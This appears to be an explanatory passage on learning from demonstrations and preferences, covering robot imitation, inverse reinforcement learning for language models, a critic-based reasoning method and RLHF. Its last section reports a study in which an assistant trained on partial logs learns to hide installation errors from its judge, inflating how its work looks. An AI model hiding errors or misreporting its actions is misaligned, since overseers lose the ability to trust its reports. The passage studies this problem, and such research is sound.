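*UniLAP* (Yao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same latent actions for people and several kinds of robot, but each new robot still needs labelled demonstrations to train its own decoder and fine-tune the policy. On six simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, the method succeeded 42.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best alternative.

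Whether human video saves money therefore depends on how many robot demonstrations it replaces. Hsu and Stone used 40 videos per task to raise the success rate on a real arm by 22 percentage points, but they didn't measure how many extra robot demonstrations would have produced the same gain.

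## Language models: every word recorded, the reasoning not

A language model learns from people's writing and produces writing, so it doesn't have to translate a demonstrator's actions into those of a different body. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. The dynamics add the token to the end of the text. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the writer chooses "is", the next state will be "The color of the sky is".

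Language models look like the ideal case for inverse reinforcement learning. The learner observes every state exactly, without a sensor, and can always work out the action from two successive states. It also knows the dynamics, so only the reward function is unknown. The learner can try as many continuations as it likes without anyone having to reset a physical setup.

### Cloning text and inferring rewards from it

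The usual way to train a language model on example answers is behavioural cloning, which researchers in this field call supervised fine-tuning. As in other uses of behavioural cloning, one mistake can lead to others. Sun and van der Schaar repeat a 2011 result that the guaranteed limit on a clone's mistakes grows with the square of the text's length. If a clone picks a wrong token once in 10,000 when it continues human text, the limit for a 100-token answer of its own is about one mistake (100²/10,000), ignoring a constant. If a demonstrator also supplied the right next token for the clone's own unfinished answers during training, the limit would be about a hundredth of a mistake.

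Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether inferring rewards would work better than cloning. Their main method learns from the recorded text alone and minimises the average of

−log π(a|s) + λ(v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′))²

The first term is ordinary cloning, which maximises the probability of the recorded token a given the text s. In the second term, v is the value of the text before and after the token is added. Apart from its scale, the expression in brackets is the reward that Cao and colleagues derived for the maximum causal entropy model, where any choice of v fits the demonstrations. Squaring it favours rewards close to zero. If λ is zero, only the first term remains.

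They trained models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards, on summaries, school mathematics and translation. The method performed as well as cloning or slightly better, and its answers were more varied. For the smallest model, each training update took 196 milliseconds, versus 189 for cloning. GAIL, the classifier-based method from the robot experiments, took 451 milliseconds, plus about as long again to generate text for the classifier. GAIL also had to start from a model already trained by cloning.

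Training the model on its own text with the main method made its answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics of text generation, where a model can only add tokens and can't remove a wrong one, whereas a robot that misses a block can go back for it.

They also checked whether the inferred rewards tracked answer quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one measure of summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. The first two measures count the words an answer shares with a human-written one, so those rewards may mostly reflect resemblance to the demonstrations. Only the mathematics measure tests whether the answer is right. The researchers suggest that its correlation is low because the score depends only on the final number, not on the rest of the text.

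Work on explicit rewards has continued in 2026. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to learn the reward and the policy together, by training the reward to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses demonstrators of uneven ability. Its language-model experiment uses arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to a calculator tool. Each training question has one optimal answer and answers from five demonstrators.

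### What a finished text leaves out

Suppose a puzzle asks for an expression that equals 24 and uses 19, 11, 48 and 6 once each. One answer is 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The person who wrote it may have tried a dozen other combinations on scrap paper first. A model trained to imitate such answers has to write "48" before writing any working.

Even the recorded sequence of actions is partly inaccurate. People delete sentences, move paragraphs and write the introduction last, but the finished text looks as if they had typed it from beginning to end without revising.

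The record also omits what the writer knew. If someone writes "The meeting is on Tuesday" after reading an email, and the record leaves out the email, a clone learns to name a day even when it has no way of knowing the right one. The writer's purpose may also be unclear, since a glowing review could come from a happy customer or from the manufacturer. Both knowledge and purpose are hidden context, like the blood pressure missing from the medical records.

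### Learning to reason from answers alone

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tried to get a model to write out its reasoning before each answer, although the demonstrations contained only questions and answers.

In principle, the model could treat the reasoning as a gap in the record and add up the probabilities of everything that might fill it:

π(a|q) = Σ π(a, z|q)

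Here q is the question, a is the answer and z is one possible piece of reasoning. Mai and colleagues did this for missing stretches of taxi routes, but a road network limits where a taxi can go. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible pieces of reasoning ten tokens long, and Cai and colleagues allowed about 2,000 tokens.

They avoid the sum by learning a reward r(a, q) that depends only on the question and the answer. The best policy for that reward, if a penalty keeps it close to the original model π₀, is

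π(a|q) = π₀(a|q) exp(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q)

This is the maximum entropy formula with the original model as the starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The learner fits the reward by raising it for the demonstrators' answers and lowering it for the model's own, so the adjustments cancel out when the two kinds of answer match. The model finds its own reasoning by trial and error, and reinforcement learning makes reasoning that led to a rewarded answer more likely.

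The reward comes from a *critic*, which is the same language model with different instructions. It receives a question with two answers, one from the demonstrator and one from the model, and has to pick out the demonstrator's. It can also declare a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Reward to the critic | Reward to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the demonstrator's answer | 1 | 0 |
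| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic therefore earns more reward by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55 per cent sure. When the model's answer is as good as the demonstrator's, a tie gives the model a steady reward of 0.6, whereas forcing the critic to guess would give the model 0 or 1 at random.

Half of the critic's training examples come from earlier rounds. Without them, the model could cycle through a few tricks, returning to each one once the critic could no longer detect it.

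### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

Cai and colleagues tested the method on number puzzles like the one above, on general mathematics problems and on poetry. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the puzzles and mathematics problems, and the percentage of the model's poems that a judge preferred to the original poet's. The puzzle model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion.

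| Task | Before training | Cloning | Best other method without a checker | With the critic | With an automatic answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | none available |

The written reasoning accounted for much of the difference in the puzzles. The model would try a combination, note that the result was too high or too low, and try another, so it could recover from a mistake without deleting anything. When the model could write only 256 tokens, it solved 33.1 per cent of the puzzles, fewer than the clone. With 4,096 tokens it solved 61.3 per cent, while extra tokens didn't help the clone.

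The mathematics result is less surprising than it looks, because the demonstrations also serve as an answer key. If the model's answer matches the demonstrator's, the critic can't tell them apart, and its best choice is to declare a tie. Poetry has no answer key, so it is a better test of learning from demonstrations alone. But GPT-5 both wrote the prompts for the poems and judged the results, and the model's performance rose and fell during training.

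The demonstrator in the puzzles was also GPT-5, so the experiment shows a small model learning from a stronger one's answers. The method requires the learner's reasoning to lead to similar answers, but not to resemble the demonstrator's reasoning. For example, a poem about a father leaving may come from a plan to include sensory details instead of from a memory.

The critic remains useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. However, the critic's preferences could change greatly during training, and Cai and colleagues couldn't extract a stable, readable set of standards from it, so they had no clear account of what the demonstrators wanted.

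### Comparing instead of demonstrating

All these methods need someone to write a good answer. Sun and van der Schaar point out that people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write one, and that comparisons are cheaper to collect in large numbers. Companies therefore train many chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which infers a reward function from such choices.

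For some tasks, a demonstration isn't possible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody could demonstrate this with their own body, and writing a reward function for a good backflip is hard, but anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

Their method repeats three steps:

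1. The robot acts, using reinforcement learning to earn as much of the current estimated reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one or calls them equal. The person can also skip a pair.
3. A neural network adjusts the estimated reward to fit all the choices so far.

The third step uses the *Bradley–Terry formula*:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

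R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two clips. If the totals are equal, the person chooses each clip half the time. If clip 1's total is 1.39 higher, the person prefers it four times in five. The same gap came up for the traveller who took the road on eight mornings out of ten, because this is the maximum entropy formula with only two trajectories. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since someone can press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious.

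The robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour. They judged the result by watching it. The evidence from standard simulated robot tasks is stronger because those tasks have known reward functions. With 700 human comparisons per task, mostly from contractors, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

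Later, *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the same kind of robot double backflips from 300 comparisons. The reward had to depend on the whole movement. One based only on the current state and action failed, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has already turned over.

Learning from comparisons doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the task. The learner produces the trajectories, so it has a complete record of its own commands and doesn't have to translate anyone else's.

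The comparisons have to be collected throughout training, as the learner's behavior changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

The person judging also has to see whatever the reward should depend on. The standard robot tasks penalise large turning forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because the forces aren't directly visible in the clips. The ball sorter's grip posed the same difficulty, except that here the judge is the one who can't see the relevant detail.

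### A judge who sees only the log

Someone using a chatbot that searches the web usually sees its answer but not the pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people judge behaviour they can only partly observe. They assume the judge forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the record with the higher expected reward under that belief. Standard training treats the judge's choices as if they were based on what really happened.

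In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a second program, CUDA. The judge sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. The assistant loses 5 points for a failed attempt and 1 more for hiding the error message.

Suppose the second installation works half the time. If the assistant shows errors, it earns 11 or −4, an average of 3.5. If it hides them, it earns 11 or −5, an average of 3, so showing errors is better.

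The judge can't see that difference. When a hidden attempt fails, the log shows only that the drivers installed successfully, as it would if the assistant had stopped there. If the judge thinks the two explanations are equally likely, the log appears to be worth the average of 1 and −5, which is −2, whereas a log with an open failure is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore appears to earn 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 on average.

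| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True average | Average as it appears to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard training selects the last option. More comparisons wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the apparent values more precisely. This can happen without the assistant intending to deceive, since training strengthens the behaviour that looks best.

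A more suspicious judge would solve this particular problem. If the judge thought an error-free log had more than a five in six chance of hiding an error, showing errors would look better. But suspicion can cause a different mistake. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. If the judge is 90 per cent sure that an error-free log hides a failure, stopping appears to earn −4.4. Trying openly earns −2.5, which looks better, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

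Lang and colleagues call the first mistake *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better by making the judge overestimate it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real reward to stop the judge underestimating it. Suppose the same situation always produces the same observation, and training selects a policy that looks best but isn't. They prove that this policy must show at least one of the two mistakes when compared with any truly best policy that doesn't also look best.

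### When modelling the judge's view helps

To account for the judge's limited view, the learner needs a model of what the judge would believe after seeing each possible log. It can then search for a reward function that explains the judge's choices given those beliefs.

Even this may leave the reward ambiguous, much as demonstrations in a single world do. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose the judge considers the two settings equally likely, and the true reward for success is 10 under both. A reward of 30 with errors hidden and −10 with errors shown has the same average, so it fits all of the judge's comparisons equally well. A learner that picks that reward function will hide errors.

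Lang and colleagues showed that the ambiguity disappears if every change to the reward function that alters the total reward of at least one possible history also alters the total that the judge, given their beliefs, expects for at least one log. Unlimited comparisons then determine the total reward of every history, apart from a constant that affects no decision. Under the same condition, small enough errors in the learner's assumptions about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals.

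Their second example meets the condition. An assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on for it. By default, the log shows an error if the NumPy installation fails and nothing if it succeeds. A trusting judge assumes that no message means success, so standard training teaches the assistant to skip NumPy. A sceptical judge assumes the assistant didn't try, so the assistant learns to produce a long log that nobody wants to read. When the learner modelled the judge's beliefs, it found the best policy in both cases.

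The researchers tested four cases with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training failed in all four. Modelling the judge's view led to the best policy in three, but in one of those, the CUDA example with a suspicious judge, the ambiguity remained and the researchers attributed the success to luck. It failed in the fourth, the CUDA example in the table above, where the learner still hid the errors.

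Real people's beliefs would be much harder to specify. Nobody forms an opinion about every file on a computer, and two judges may interpret the same silence differently. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the facts that affect the reward. Another possibility is to inspect some attempts fully and combine those judgments with easier ones based on the log. The judge could also question the assistant about what it did, but would need a way to tell whether the answers were true.
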